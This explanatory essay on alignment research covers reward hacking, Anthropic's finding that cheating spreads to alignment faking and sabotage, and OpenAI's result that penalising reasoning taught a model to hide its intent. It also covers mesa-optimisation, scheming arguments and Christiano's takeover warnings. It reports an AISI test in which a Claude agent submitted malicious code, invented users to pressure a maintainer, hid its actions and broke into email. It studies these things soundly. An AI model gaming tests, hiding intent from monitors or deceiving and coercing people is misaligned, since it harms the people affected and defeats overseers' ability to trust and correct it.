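Reward hacking means scoring highly through a strategy the designers didn't intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways and increasingly cheat on tests. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems mostly found their hacks by random exploration, while recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps. This fits the selection argument, because a model that can predict the grader's response doesn't have to find each cheat by chance.

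In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes an estimate of "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to the account of the lectures in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said models can recognise tests and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, models may be getting better test results partly because they understand the test better.

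Christiano's main example comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented other users to pressure the project's maintainer. Field reports that it also tried to hide what it had done and broke into the maintainer's email. The failure is serious whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the model was seeking reward, because an agent intent on finishing its task could have done the same as one that wanted a high score.

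Better grading would remove some of the incentive to cheat. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the experiment. The coding tasks did not directly reward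 any of these other behaviors.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes attempts to stop a model's cheating in training from spreading to other misconduct. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted over many steps. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other misconduct.

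The optimisation view predicts that a model will do more of what training rewards, which explains the cheating but not its spread. The effect of the instruction permitting cheating is even harder to predict from the reward, because the same acts earned the same reward with and without it. But the effect is consistent with the training rule, which changes the probability of an action in a given situation, and the instruction is part of that situation. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it. To reach 99%, the log-odds of cheating have to rise by 9.2 without permission but only by 2.4 with it. Training with permission may therefore change the model less.

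What the model learned in pretraining about cheating probably matters too. If text about cheats often describes people who also lie and sabotage, rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen all three tendencies. If the prompt permits cheating, the same act follows instructions. Mallen gives a similar reason to use such prompts, that they stop the reward from working against a motive to follow instructions. These explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

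### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a language model's written reasoning to look for misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested what happens when training also penalises reasoning that reveals an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating.

Training did lower what the penalty measured, as the optimisation view predicts. A model could reduce the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about it. If a cheat gains 1 point and revealing it loses half a point, a perfect reward-maximiser would cheat without revealing it. But real training may stop well short of that point. Predicting the result would require knowing how closely the model's written reasoning was tied to its actions, and which was easier for training to change. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers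 may have to avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning if they want to keep using it to catch misconduct.

### When a search finds another search

A trained system would have a goal in a stronger sense if it compared possible plans and chose the one that best served some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a system a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimiser. The two can have different objectives. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for instance, but people plan for many other things. A mesa-optimiser's objective needs to agree with the training objective only in the situations that training covers. In other situations, the system could use its full planning ability to pursue something different.

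Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour networks that carry out a search themselves, because search is compact. A search method and a short objective take up less space than a stored response to every situation, and the network can use them to work out responses when it needs them, including in situations it has never encountered. If training is biased towards simple solutions, this compactness is an advantage.

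Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that measuring a program's simplicity by its length ignores its running time. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network trained by gradient descent has a fixed amount of computation per answer, so a shorter program that needs more computation has no advantage. Vendrov's example is a network with 50 steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or five billion in all. If judging one position in a game took a million of these operations, the network could compare at most 5,000 positions. With 30 possible moves per turn, it could look two moves ahead, which takes 900 positions, but not three, which takes 27,000. It might do better to use the computation to recognize which moves tend to work.

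Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have so few regularities to learn that search may be the best a network can do. The argument also applies only to systems that compare many candidates. A thermostat steers towards a temperature without comparing plans, and training could produce a much more capable system that steers towards outcomes in a similar way. A system without inner search could therefore still have goals.

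Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replies that efficient search rarely compares whole plans. Someone planning a shopping trip may first look for a free hour, then choose a shop near wherever they will be, without listing every combination of time and shop. Route-finding programs also work on parts of the problem. If a journey passes through five stages with a choice of ten towns at each, there are 100,000 complete routes but only 420 roads between neighbouring stages, counting the start and destination. A program can find the best route by working out the best way to reach each town in turn.

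A general way of searching can also be reused. Ignoring most of the constraints on a problem gives an easier problem, whose solution helps with the original. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first. Such rules of thumb depend more on the surroundings than on the goal, so a network could use the same ones for many tasks. Each part of a problem is also a problem, so a network that can reuse one search process needs less machinery than one with a separate method for each part.

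In the comments, Vendrov agreed that general ways of generating shortcuts are a strong reason to expect inner search. But Vendrov thought the argument from repeated use applied only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, which ordinary transformers did not do. That objection is weaker now, because a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can reuse the same weights for each part of a problem. It can also do far more computation per answer than a single pass allows.

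Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, saying that training favours small weights rather than short programs, and that models like GPT-3 could be shrunk only about twofold before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that if half of a network's directions were free, that would already be a very large volume of parameter space. The compactness argument is unsettled, but the case for some form of search in capable models no longer depends on it.

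The kind of search Wentworth describes takes a goal as input, so the same process can be used for many goals, including one in a user's request. Finding a search process inside a network would therefore not be enough to show that the network has a fixed objective of its own.

### Counting deceptive models

A system with a long-term goal of its own may have a reason to hide that goal. It could avoid having the goal changed, and gain influence later, by scoring well in training. This is the scheming motive in the table above. Some researchers think it is likely because many different goals would lead to it. A system that wanted to make paperclips, prove theorems or preserve forests would have the same reason to score well, whereas only a few motives are directed at reward itself. Most of the weight settings that score well might therefore produce schemers.

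In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet training usually finds functions that generalise. Counting possibilities gives the right answer only if the learner is equally likely to reach each of them. It is also unclear what to count, since "make paperclips" could be one goal or thousands, depending on whether making paperclips of each colour counts as a separate goal.

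A sounder version would weight each motive g by its probability P(g) under the actual training process:

P(scheming | high score) = Σ P(g) over schemers / Σ P(g) over all motives that score well

Suppose there are a million scheming motives, each with a probability of 10^−12, and one motive to do the task as intended, with a probability of 10^−4. The scheming motives have a total probability of 10^−6, so the intended motive is a hundred times as likely as all of them together. If each scheming motive had a probability of 10^−9 instead, together they would be ten times as likely as the intended motive, although there are no more of them than before. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore defeats the simple counting argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because a learner's bias could also favour scheming motives.

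Mallen lists reasons why training might or might not favour schemers, which score well in training to serve a long-term goal. One such goal can motivate high-scoring behaviour on every task, which may take fewer weights than a separate motive for each. But a schemer has to work out repeatedly why scoring well serves its goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step and a system with narrow habits can skip even more of the reasoning. A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

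Developers can also select among models by discarding those that misbehave in tests, which works against reward-seekers that accept a reward for causing harm. A schemer would try to pass the tests, so careless testing could favour schemers, although a schemer that mistook a test for a real opportunity would reveal itself. The balance between these pressures depends on the probabilities in the formula, and the methods described earlier for measuring volume have so far been reliable only for networks much smaller than the models people worry about.
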